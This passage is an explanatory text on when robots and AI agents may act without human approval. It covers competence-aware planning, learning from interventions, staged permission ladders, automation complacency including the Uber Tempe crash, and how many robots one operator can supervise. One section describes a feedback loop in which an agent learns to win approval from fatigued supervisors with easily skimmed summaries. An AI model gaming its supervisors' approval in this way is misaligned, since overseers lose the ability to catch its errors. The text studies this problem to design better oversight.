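This test is strict. A robot with a true success rate of 0.99, good enough to cross alone, has only a 22% chance of completing 149 crossings without a failure. The company could allow for one failure, but it would then need 236 trials to support the same claim. It must not restart the count after every failure, because a robot with a success rate of 0.97 would reach an unbroken run of 149 after about 3,100 crossings on average, just by trying often enough.

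The trials also have to be independent and similar to the crossings the robot will face. A hundred and forty-nine trips across one quiet street on a dry afternoon are closer to one trial repeated many times. A robot can also pass on its average success rate while being dangerous in a minority of cases. If 95% of crossings are dry and the robot succeeds at 99% of those but only 80% of the wet ones, its overall rate is 98.05% and it passes. On a wet road, however, its average loss from going alone would be 20, ten times the loss from asking. Permission should therefore depend on the conditions as well as the task.

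After a policy update, the 149 crossings may no longer show how reliable the robot is, because an earlier version made them. The company could repeat the trials for each version, but at ten crossings a day this would take 15 days, and a robot that updates every night would never finish. The old trials keep some value if engineers can limit how much an update changes. For example, if they can show that the update raised the failure rate by at most half a percentage point, the earlier record needs to support a failure rate below 1.5%, which takes 199 failure-free trials. Without such a limit, the old record is only a reason to expect that the new policy will probably do well.

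### Competence-aware systems

The rule offers only two options, but a robot can get help in several ways, and it may have to learn how often people will give it. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, built this into a robot's planning. Their main example uses four levels:

- At level 0, a person performs the action.
- At level 1, the robot asks for approval and waits for it.
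- At level 2, the robot acts while a person watches and can override it.
- At level 3, the robot acts without supervision.

The robot needs three models to make a plan, which specifies an action and a level of autonomy for every situation. The domain model gives the probable result and cost of each action. The autonomy model lists the levels people allow for each action in each situation (the autonomy profile). The human feedback model estimates how likely the person is to approve, refuse or override an action, and how much effort each kind of involvement takes. The robot then looks for the allowed plan with the lowest expected total cost, counting both the journey and the human effort.

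The robot expects different outcomes at each level. At level 1, it asks before acting and stays where it is if refused. At level 2, it acts unless the person overrides it, in which case it ends up wherever the person takes it. Suppose having an operator drive the robot over a crossing carries a penalty of 6, each request for approval carries a penalty of 2, and a refused robot waits and asks again. If the operator approves each request with probability *a*, the robot needs 1/*a* requests on average, for an expected penalty of 2/*a*. On an open road where she approves 80% of requests, asking has an expected penalty of 2.5, which is lower than the penalty for handing over. At a blind corner where she approves only 20%, the expected penalty is 10, so the robot should hand over control straight away.

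The robot starts with poor estimates of what the person will do and improves them with each response. It can't learn about a level of autonomy it never uses, so it must sometimes try a neighbouring one, preferring those with lower expected costs. Basich and colleagues add a safeguard called gated exploration, which requires the robot to get a person's permission before trying a level outside its autonomy profile. They recommend starting with a tight profile where failure would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians, and a looser one where the consequences would be minor.

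They define competence as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, given perfect knowledge of how the person responds. This is usually the highest level the person would allow, but a level that needs frequent overrides may have a higher expected cost than a lower one. Competence depends on the person as well as the robot, so the same robot is less competent, in this sense, when it works with someone who underrates it.

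Basich and colleagues prove that the robot eventually settles on this level in every situation, whatever its initial estimates of the person's feedback. Given enough responses, its estimates approach her true behaviour, so it can work out which level is cheapest. Exploration always leaves some chance of reaching that level. The proof has several conditions:

- The person responds consistently, and the pattern of her responses does not change.
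- The robot keeps encountering every combination of situation and action.
- The person is willing to allow the cheapest level and every level on some path to it.

Consistent feedback can look random to a robot that lacks the relevant concept. Basich and colleagues imagine a robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them, and cannot tell which doors need which. Its operator correctly approves only the doors that open with a push, but the robot finds no pattern in her answers. It still settles on a level of autonomy, though perhaps a low one. In this case, the robot asks her more often than necessary, which is better than causing an accident.

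The method was tested on a simulated campus delivery robot, which had to cross roads with different amounts of traffic and pass through doors whose colours had a different meaning in each building. The robot could not perceive which crossings had poor visibility and had to learn this from feedback. At obstacles, it could use only levels 0 and 1 at first. When it repeated a single delivery, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150 it asked for none, took 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the other 12.5% to a person. By then it was choosing the right level in almost all the situations it could still reach.

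When the start and destination varied, the robot needed about 450 episodes to come close to the right level everywhere on the campus. The robot needed only around 275 pieces of feedback in the first experiment and 375 in the second, mostly early on. All the feedback came from help the robot needed anyway, so nobody had to do extra work to train it. In a third simulation, a car learned to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It reached the right level in almost 90% of situations with fewer than 60 pieces of feedback.

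The low human effort is encouraging, but the 90% figure is hard to interpret for a car because the remaining situations were ones it had rarely or never entered, and rare situations may be the most dangerous. For this reason, Basich and colleagues limited how far the car could generalise from one approval to another. If it had permission to edge out when an oncoming vehicle was far away, it could not apply that permission at any other distance. They left experiments with people to future work.

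The method is also harder to apply to a robot that keeps learning. Basich and colleagues allow the operator's feedback to change as she gets to know the robot, since it should eventually settle. But this holds only if the robot's abilities stay fixed, and an update changes them. At level 3 of their four-level example, the robot crosses unsupervised and nobody approves or overrides its crossings, so if its policy gets worse after an update, it receives no feedback that would lower its level. A company using this method would have to return the robot to level 2 after each significant update or keep watching a sample of its level 3 crossings.

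### Robots that learn from interventions

With competence-aware planning, a robot learns when to ask for help. The help can also make it better at the task, because a correction shows what it should have done.

Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, used this idea to train a robot tutor. Their method, SPARC (supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies), starts with a robot that does nothing by itself. A human teacher selects its actions on a tablet, and the robot begins to suggest actions based on her earlier selections. She can confirm a suggestion, reject it or choose something else, and the robot learns from her response. If she does nothing, it carries out the suggestion after a short delay.

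That delay moves the teacher from being in the loop, where she selects every action, to being on the loop. The robot now treats her silence as consent, so she has to react in time to prevent a mistake. This saves her effort as the robot improves, but it also means that the robot acts when she is distracted.

Senft and colleagues tried SPARC with 75 children in a school, mostly aged 8 to 10. The children played a touchscreen game where they had to keep ten animals alive by finding out what each one ate. The robot could encourage a child, repeat the rules, draw attention to an animal or move an animal towards its food. It had 655 possible actions and chose among them using 210 numbers that described the game and recent events. For one group of 25 children, the robot gave instructions and then stayed passive. For the second group, it learned under the teacher's supervision. For the third, it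 used the policy learned with the second group, but without supervision.

A record of one minute with the twenty-third child shows how the supervision worked. The robot proposed encouraging the child, and the teacher confirmed the action about two seconds later. The robot then proposed reminding the child of the rules, but the teacher chose to wait. When it proposed congratulating the child, the teacher had it move the mouse towards some wheat instead. The child tried other animals first, then fed the wheat to the mouse.

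The unsupervised robot used roughly the same actions as the teacher. It almost never used an action that she had avoided, such as moving an animal away from its prey, and it gave praise and encouragement more often than reminders. But it used some actions at different rates than she did. Senft and colleagues measured this with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference. The factor was about 38 for congratulations, 1,600 for reminders and over 50,000 for encouragement, all in favour of a difference. There was no clear evidence of a difference for drawing attention. The researchers suspect that the differences came from the learning method, which reuses some of the teacher's examples much more often than others.

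A teacher can approve each of a robot's suggestions on its merits and still end up with a robot that encourages children far more or less often than she would. Before letting the robot work unsupervised, people should compare its overall pattern of behaviour with the teacher's, as well as checking individual actions. Only one person taught the robot, so we can't tell from the study how the method would work with another teacher, or with two who disagree.

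Later work applied interventions to robot arms, where success is easier to measure. Sirius, which Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues presented in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), lets a robot work while a person watches and takes over when necessary. Training then gives more weight to the human's actions and less to what the robot did just before the takeover, when it is assumed to have been going wrong already. Sirius improved on earlier methods' success rates by 8% in simulation and 27% on real hardware. The weighting is sensible because a robot that copied whole runs would also copy the mistakes that led to takeovers, but it assumes that the person stepped in for a good reason and at about the right time.

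Sirius imitates people, so it has trouble outperforming them. HIL-SERL (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines human interventions with reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and reward. A person steps in when the robot gets stuck, and the robot learns from both her corrections and its own attempts. It reached near-perfect success on tasks such as precise assembly after one to two and a half hours of training. Its success rate was on average twice that of imitation, and it worked 1.8 times as fast. A person can therefore help most at the beginning, when random attempts would waste time or break parts, then leave the robot to find faster methods.

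Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied a related method called Recap to a general-purpose robot model in November 2025. The model learned from demonstrations, from its own successes and failures, and from corrections that people made while it worked. Its tasks included making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. The company reported that Recap more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

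These methods raise *p*, but they don't determine when *p* is high enough. Halving a failure rate of 10% leaves 5%, which is still too high for a robot to act alone when a failure is 50 times as bad as asking for help. A drop in interventions may mean that the robot has improved, but it may also mean that the tasks have become easier or the person more tolerant. Each round of training also produces a new policy, so the company has to decide how much of the old policy's record to carry over.

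### The Digital Apprentice

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose explicit rules for widening and narrowing permission. Both work at Pheo, a company, and they designed the framework for AI agents that do professional work in text, such as drafting advice. The agent's authority grows one skill at a time, through four stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the person does |
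|---|---|---|
| Observation | Watches people work and produces nothing | Guides its conclusions |
| Sandbox | Drafts in isolation | Reviews every output |
| Draft | Prepares outputs for use | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Performs the skill under continuous monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

The agent enters the sandbox when a person authorises it after a period of observation. For each later promotion, the system divides the agent's work into windows of *N* outputs and calculates ρ, the share of outputs in each window that a human had to correct. The agent can move up only if ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier and below a fixed limit. If there is a validated way to score quality, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion, and the system records who did so.

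A skill is demoted automatically if ρ rises above another limit or the agent's inputs look too unfamiliar. To regain the lost stage, the agent has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. On a Saturday night, for example, a delivery robot could immediately lose permission to climb kerbs, but the decision to restore it would wait until a manager had looked at the evidence.

This asymmetry makes sense under the act-or-ask rule. Suppose *L* is 100 and *c* is 2. A robot that asks when it should have acted loses at most 2, but if it is certain to fail and acts anyway, it loses 98 more than it would have by asking. Fast demotion and slow promotion lead to more unnecessary questions in order to avoid these larger losses.

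The promotion rule, read literally, requires the correction rate to fall, so an agent that needed no corrections three windows ago can never qualify, however well it performs. A company could easily fix this by dropping the requirement once the rate is low enough. The other condition would still keep out an agent that is improving but not yet good.

Treating skills separately is harder for a robot with a single learned policy. If engineers retrain it on failed kerb climbs, the update may also change how it crosses roads. Its permission to cross would then be based on its record from before the change. Weber and Taneja demote a skill when its correction rate is high or its inputs are unfamiliar, so an update alone would not send it back for review. They do have the system test updates and reject those that lower its quality scores.

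Before any retraining, however, the system can store each correction and retrieve it when a similar case comes up, leaving the underlying model unchanged. This is easy to undo, because someone can delete a correction that turns out to be wrong. The company would use the corrections to retrain the model only after enough had accumulated. A delivery robot could similarly store a note to slow down outside a particular eye clinic, long before engineers tried to train its policy to respond to white canes.

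Weber and Taneja report a small trial that covers only part of the design. One language model answered between 40 and 60 prompts in each condition, and another scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities. The average score was 0.717 when the answering model could only look up source documents, and 0.957 after it had also received material on the professional's methods and style. When the topic changed, the average fell slightly to 0.930, but the score for giving a practical next step was only 0.770. A method that combined several candidate answers raised that score to 0.905 and brought the average back up.

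The modest fall in the average shows why a company should track separate qualities before demoting an agent. But the scores came from a language model before any human review, and Weber and Taneja give no confidence intervals. The trial did not test the promotion ladder, so it is not evidence that agents promoted this way cause fewer failures than agents given full authority on the first day.

### Who judges the machine's competence

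One objection to all these schemes is that the machine helps estimate its own competence. A robot that overestimates *p* will act when it should ask. If the robot puts its chance of crossing safely at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.9, it goes alone and loses 10 on average instead of 2. The less a robot knows about a situation, the less reliable its estimate may be. The off-switch game also shows that greater confidence gives a robot less reason to defer.

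In Basich and colleagues' system, the robot predicts whether a person would approve or override it, then checks that prediction against what the person does. This improves on having the robot judge its own ability directly because it uses outside evidence, but it also makes the result depend on the person's judgement. If the person trusts the robot too much, the robot will correctly learn that they rarely intervene and infer that it needs little supervision.

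The human gate offers some further protection. Under both gated exploration and the Digital Apprentice, the machine's estimate can lead to a request for more freedom, but only a person can grant it. That person needs more evidence than the machine's own summary. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend planting errors occasionally. Suppose a reviewer corrects 2% of an agent's outputs but finds only 10 of 50 planted errors. If she misses real errors at the same rate, the agent's true error rate is about 10%, and it should not be promoted on the basis of her corrections.

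An outside body could also judge the evidence. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular components in a particular environment. The developer would submit the agent with a case that it behaves at that level and no higher, and the certifier would run its own tests. A change to the agent or its environment can invalidate the certificate. That rule would fill the gap in the Digital Apprentice's demotion triggers, but a robot that updates every night would constantly need its certificate renewed. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates. Someone would still have to decide which updates are minor, and a small change to a neural network's weights can have a large effect on its behaviour.

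Their proposed test also measures something slightly different from what the certificate needs. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then with increasing human involvement until it succeeds often enough. Its level depends on the least involvement it needed, which is a measure of capability. But by their own argument, a capable agent may still be designed to ask before every action. A certifier would therefore need a second test of whether the agent asks when its permission requires it to.

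People can also require the robot to ask in certain situations, however confident it is. An operator could list every railway crossing, for example, just as a user of Feng and colleagues' level 4 agents can specify in advance which actions need approval. The robot could still ask more often than the list requires when it is uncertain, but never less. If its uncertainty estimate is wrong, it may ask too often on easy streets or fail to ask in a dangerous place that nobody listed.

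To catch those failures, people have to review some of the cases in which the robot did not ask. A company might review a random 5% of unsupervised crossings, regardless of the robot's confidence. If reviewers recognise every failure they see, an average of 20 failures will have occurred by the time they find one. That average depends only on the share of crossings reviewed, not on how common failures are. A company that could tolerate an average of no more than two failures would have to review half of all crossings, and might as well have the robot ask.

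## Whether people can supervise well

Reviewing a robot's unsupervised crossings helps only if the reviewers recognise failures. Stop buttons, approvals and legal duties of oversight also depend on people recognising failures. Research on automation gives good reasons to doubt that they will, because people find it hard to keep watching a machine that usually works, and they lose the skills they would need to take over from it.

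### Ironies of automation

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with industrial process plants, where a computer handles normal running and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. Automation also makes these tasks harder.

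Manual skill fades when people do not use it. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct. An expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner when she takes over. At that point something has probably gone wrong with the process, so she needs more skill than usual.

To take over, an operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant is doing. A remote operator who answers a call from a delivery robot at a kerb has to understand the situation in seconds.

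Studies of vigilance suggest that monitoring is no easier than taking over. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write numbers down without taking them in.

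Bainbridge goes further and calls the monitor's task impossible. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the monitor cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the monitor's judgement should prevail. This argument is weaker for many robots, since an operator who could not plan a path through a crowd can still see that the robot is about to hit someone.

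### Out of the loop

In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) write that when automation removes people from direct, real-time control, they miss changes they should respond to, trust the computer too much, lose track of what the system is doing and forget how to control it by hand. Kaber and Endsley include people who only accept or reject a computer's actions in this group, so a person in the loop can have the same problems.

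Overtrust usually develops with highly reliable automation, because people's confidence in it is justified most of the time. Automation can also hide signs that something is wrong. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot did not notice the fault until the autopilot itself failed. The jet fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific before the crew regained control.

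In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge, and varied how much control people kept. They made the expert system fail and measured how long people took to decide what to do. Slower decisions were associated with poorer situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what it implies. People lost less awareness when they kept more control. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of this loss was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. If they are right, a supervisor who already has a good video feed may benefit more from having decisions to make than from a second screen.

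### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take control if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

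| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent, but its design rules out emergency braking |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer |

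The system later reclassified Herzberg as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a crash, and to rely on the operator instead. But a person who first learns of a danger 1.2 seconds before impact can do very little, so the operator could have been an effective safeguard only by watching the road continuously. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

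The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber could have expected it. Uber had fitted a camera facing the operator but rarely checked the recordings. The company had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut from two safety drivers per car to one, while its competitor Cruise used two.

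The NTSB listed other contributing factors, including Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. It did not cite a software update that surprised the operator, and it ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors. Supervision can therefore fail even when the supervisor knows the system.

The Uber crash shows how a company can come to depend on a person's attention while removing what supports it. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving. A single crash can't show how often supervision fails, because crash investigations don't count the collisions that attentive operators prevent.

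### Ten harmful actions in ten thousand

When harmful actions are rare, even a fairly good reviewer will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a fleet takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones will catch 8 harmful actions, miss 2 and raise about 200 false alarms, so only about one flag in 26 will be correct. At five seconds per action, reviewing a day's actions would take almost 14 hours.

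Her work may still be worthwhile. If a failure counts as a loss of 100 and an interruption as a loss of 2, as in the earlier crossing example, her catches prevent a loss of 800 and her flags add a loss of 416. But the company has to be careful about training on those flags, because if it teaches the policy to avoid everything she rejects, about 96% of the training examples will be harmless actions.

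Now suppose updates reduce the harmful actions to one a day. If the reviewer performs as before, she still raises about 200 false alarms a day, but only one flag in 251 is correct. The flags cost about 400 and save 80, so reviewing every action is no longer worthwhile. She also has less reason to expect the next action to be harmful, which makes it harder to keep looking.

When a system improves, a large enough decline in its supervisor's attention can cancel out the benefit. If harmful actions fall from 10 to 5 a day while the supervisor's catch rate drops from 80% to 50%, 2.5 get through each day instead of 2, so people are worse off with the better system. If harmful actions fall to one a day, at most one can get through, even if the supervisor is asleep. The dangerous period is when the system is reliable enough that its supervisor stops paying close attention but still needs supervision.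 However, this calculation treats all harms alike, and the errors that remain after long training may be unusual ones that the supervisor is also least prepared for.

Adaptive systems are also harder to supervise because an update can change which errors the supervisor should look for. An operator who has learned that a delivery robot reacts late to dogs will watch it closely near them. After an update, the robot may handle dogs well but pass too close to prams. Suppose the operator catches 95% of familiar kinds of error and 40% of new kinds. If one error in ten is of a new kind, she misses about 10% of all errors. If half are of new kinds after the update, she misses about a third, although the robot makes no more errors than before and she is just as attentive.

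Bainbridge's account of how operators learn suggests that a written list of changes would only partly solve this. She argues that people develop working knowledge of a process through use and feedback, and that they neither understand nor remember much of what they learn only in a classroom. After every update, an operator would need some practice with the new version, preferably on recorded or simulated trips, before supervising it on the street.

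### When people and AI decide together

An attentive person can still make a machine's decisions worse by overruling it when it is right. The largest body of evidence comes from a preregistered meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024). *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reports that, on average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, while there were gains in tasks where they created something.

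Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanwashing* that human-AI combinations lost performance where the AI was better than the person, and gained where it was not. Perhaps people often cannot tell which of a better system's decisions to reject. The finding suggests that as a robot improves, the same supervisor's interventions may at some point start to do more harm than good.

However, a combination that does worse than the better of the two can still do better than the person alone. If a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI system 90% and the two together 85%, the combination counts as a loss in this comparison, even though it is more accurate than the doctor. Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally, which can hide what matters most for safety. A supervisor who wrongly stops a delivery robot ten times and prevents one serious injury has made ten mistakes and one correct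 decision, but most people would still want her supervising the robot. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence against assuming that a person improves decisions, but weak evidence against having someone who can prevent rare disasters.

Medical studies have had similar results. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies that found doctors and AI almost never achieved full complementarity, where each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Results depended heavily on how the doctor and the AI worked together and on the doctor's expertise, so a company cannot assume that a supervisor who works well in one arrangement will work well in another.

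### Oversight as an excuse

If people often supervise badly, requiring human oversight may do harm by making an unsafe system look acceptable. Ben Green made this argument about government algorithms in 2022. He wrote that such policies rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively (quoted by Wilson and colleagues). He argues that these policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. The agency can point to the official who approved each decision, even if she had no realistic chance of finding the errors.

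Legal definitions can strengthen the incentive to add a human reviewer. Wilson and colleagues note that some rights under the European Union's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a reviewer may remove a protection from the person affected. Britain's data protection regulator says human input must be meaningful. Wilson and colleagues say suppliers and researchers rarely explain how to achieve this, and call the empty use of the term "human in the loop" humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing.

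Green's argument fits the Uber crash well, although the car was a company's test vehicle. The operator's presence made it seem reasonable to test software that would not brake in some emergencies. Investigators named her distraction as the probable cause and the company's decisions as contributing factors. She was watching television, so it would be wrong to treat her only as a scapegoat. But a company that relies on human attention should have to show that its supervisors can stay attentive.

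The critique supports a stricter rule, that oversight counts as a safeguard only to the extent that somebody has measured how well it works. If a delivery company's operators catch half of all dangerous approaches, the company could claim credit for that half but would have to deal with the rest by slowing the robots down or changing the policy. The critique does not justify removing people from flawed systems, because the flaws would remain and nobody would be there to catch any of them.

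### When supervision wears people down

Repeated supervision may also make people worse at supervising. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) makes this case about software agents, which use other programs to carry out tasks in many steps. The user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, explanations and records faster than she can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. She may develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what she approves. Over time, she may also lose the skill to do the task herself, which she needs to notice mistakes.

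Mitchell and colleagues then describe how a learning system could make this worse. If training treats approval as a sign of success, a tired supervisor who accepts confident, easily skimmed summaries rewards the system for producing more of them. Those summaries are even easier to approve without thinking, which degrades the next round of training data. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the system trying to deceive anyone, as long as getting approval is easier than being correct.

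The steps in this loop are plausible, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and does not test the whole loop. Much of its evidence concerns people who use AI to do their work, such as programmers who describe losing touch with their code, or people in a brain-recording study who wrote essays with a language model. They were doing less of the task themselves, and it is hard to know how much of the effect would appear in someone whose main job was to supervise.

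Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while she follows its plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This second answer is weaker for a fleet whose operator releases updates slowly.

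### Ways to help supervisors

One remedy is to have people review fewer, better-chosen actions. Suppose a filter selects 200 of the fleet's 10,000 daily actions for review, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones, so one harmful action goes unreviewed. A reviewer with the same error rates as before catches about 7 harmful actions and raises about 4 false alarms instead of 200. She would catch slightly more harmful actions by reviewing everything, so the filter improves safety only if her catch rate rises above about 89%. That may be realistic with 200 cases rather than 10,000, but the company would have to check.

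Some evidence supports having robots ask for help selectively. Moghaddam and Alipour describe robots that use conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of options with a chosen probability of containing the right one. A robot can ask for help when the set contains more than one option. Similar sets have measurably improved people's decisions in other tasks. But the guarantee holds only if new situations resemble those used for calibration, so an update or a change in the weather can invalidate it. Explanations are a less reliable aid. Moghaddam and Alipour find that explanations reduce overreliance only when they make checking the answer easy compared with doing the task.

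Supervisors could also take a more active role. Kaber and Endsley tested ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer, from full manual control to full automation. In four ten-minute trials, thirty students had to select and eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. In two of the trials, control returned to the student three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen and asked the students what was happening.

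The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse when they and the computer devised strategies together. This suggests that people need a clear part of the job, which they don't have if the computer joins in everything they do. However, the most boxes reached the centre under full manual control, so doing more by hand did not prevent students from overlooking things. The ten-minute trials were also too short to show whether an active role preserves skill over years.

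To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggests letting them control the process by hand for a short period each shift. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) describes a related idea, adaptive automation, which the US Navy studied for fighter cockpits. The system switches its help on and off as conditions or the pilot's workload change, so some tasks return to the pilot from time to time. People may want such practice for their own reasons. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. A delivery company could have operators drive a few trips themselves each shift, though it would have to accept occasional human mistakes.

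Planted errors show whether supervisors are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting them and treating misses as a signal that a supervisor needs a break, a change of task or more training. A small number of planted errors gives only a rough measure. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50, her true catch rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%. Estimating it to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 planted errors, or 25 days at ten a day, and the robots may have had several updates by then. The test also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

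Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because the operators will stop trusting it. Planted errors need not reduce trust if the company puts them in recorded trips and tells the reviewer afterwards which errors were planted. However, the company could use the results to discipline staff. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to do well on the measure rather than at the job.

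Training can preserve skills that ordinary work no longer exercises. Bainbridge recommends simulators and observes that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training because their operators get so little practice. But no simulator can include a fault nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general problem-solving as well as responses to particular failures. Better training would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash, since the operator knew how the system worked but was not watching.

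Finally, supervisors need the authority to stop the system and no reason to avoid using that authority. An operator whose bonus depends on deliveries per hour, for example, loses money when she stops a robot. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies separate the people who oversee an agent from those who benefit from its output, and remove targets that reward fast approval. These measures are cheap and sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues offer them as untested proposals.

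Software, as well as people, should have the authority to intervene. Uber's operator had that authority but was looking at her phone, while the software that had detected Herzberg was not allowed to brake hard. Bainbridge advises shutting a process down automatically if stopping is simple and cheap, as it usually is for a slow robot on a pavement. For failures that develop within seconds, she considers a reliable automatic response necessary, however much it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process.

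## How many robots one person can supervise

A robot that can brake by itself needs its operator mainly for problems that can wait a little, such as a blocked ramp or a crossing where the lights have failed. If these problems are rare, the operator has time to help other robots too. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise without performance falling. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) takes the term from a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood. Fan-out determines how many people a company has to employ, and it also matters for safety because an operator with too many robots can't properly supervise them all.

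### A simple estimate

Suppose a robot works alone for a period called the neglect time (NT), then needs help for a period called the interaction time (IT). While it works alone, the operator can help NT/IT other robots. Counting the robot she started with,

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If each robot needs 2 minutes of help after 60 minutes alone, this gives 60/2 + 1 = 31 robots. The operator helps the first robot for 2 minutes, then the second, and so on. She finishes with the thirty-first after 62 minutes, just as the first needs her again.

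The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- All the robots need the same amount of help at the same intervals.
- Their calls are perfectly staggered, so no two robots ever need help at once.
- The operator switches between robots instantly and never rests.
- Each robot recognises when it needs help and calls for it.

Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If the operator takes 30 seconds to work out what is happening before she can help, the interaction time rises to 2.5 minutes and the fan-out falls to 25.

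The last assumption matters most for safety. If robots cannot recognise their own difficulties, somebody has to watch each one continuously, so the neglect time is zero and the formula gives a fan-out of 1. A company can also raise the calculated fan-out without improving its robots, by having them ask for help less often. Under the act-or-ask rule, for example, it could lower the success rate a robot needs before acting alone. If half the calls disappear, the neglect time doubles and the formula gives 61, whether the robots have improved or are only asking less. The definition therefore needs the condition that performance must not fall, and somebody has to check that condition separately.

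### Random calls

Real calls don't take turns. Suppose that each robot calls once an hour on average, that the calls are independent, and that they vary in length around an average of two minutes. An operator with 21 robots then has 42 minutes of work an hour, so she is busy 70% of the time. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before she answers:

wait = *S*·ρ/(1 − ρ)

Here *S* is the average length of a call and ρ is the share of time she is busy. With *S* = 2 minutes and ρ = 0.7, the average wait is about 4.7 minutes. About one call in six waits more than ten minutes, even though she is free 30% of the time.

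The formula overestimates waiting times for a small fleet because it assumes that robots already in the queue keep making new calls. Without that assumption, 21 robots keep the operator busy 65% of the time and wait 2.8 minutes on average. On the same basis, with the 31 robots that the simple estimate allows, the operator would be busy 89% of the time, calls would wait about eight minutes, and three or four robots would usually be in the queue.

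Sharing robots among operators shortens the wait considerably. If ten operators share 210 robots, each operator is still busy 70% of the time, but the average wait is only about nine seconds, according to the queueing formula for several operators. The wait is shorter because all ten are busy for only 22% of calls, whereas an operator working alone is busy for 70%. When all ten are busy, one becomes free every 12 seconds on average.

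With pooling, the operator who answers may not know the robot's street. If this adds half a minute to every call, the ten operators are busy 87.5% of the time and the average wait rises to about 70 seconds. This is still much shorter than 4.7 minutes, so pooling is worthwhile for robots that work separately. The calculation depends on the calls being independent, which they would not be after a snowfall or a faulty update.

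### A million robots

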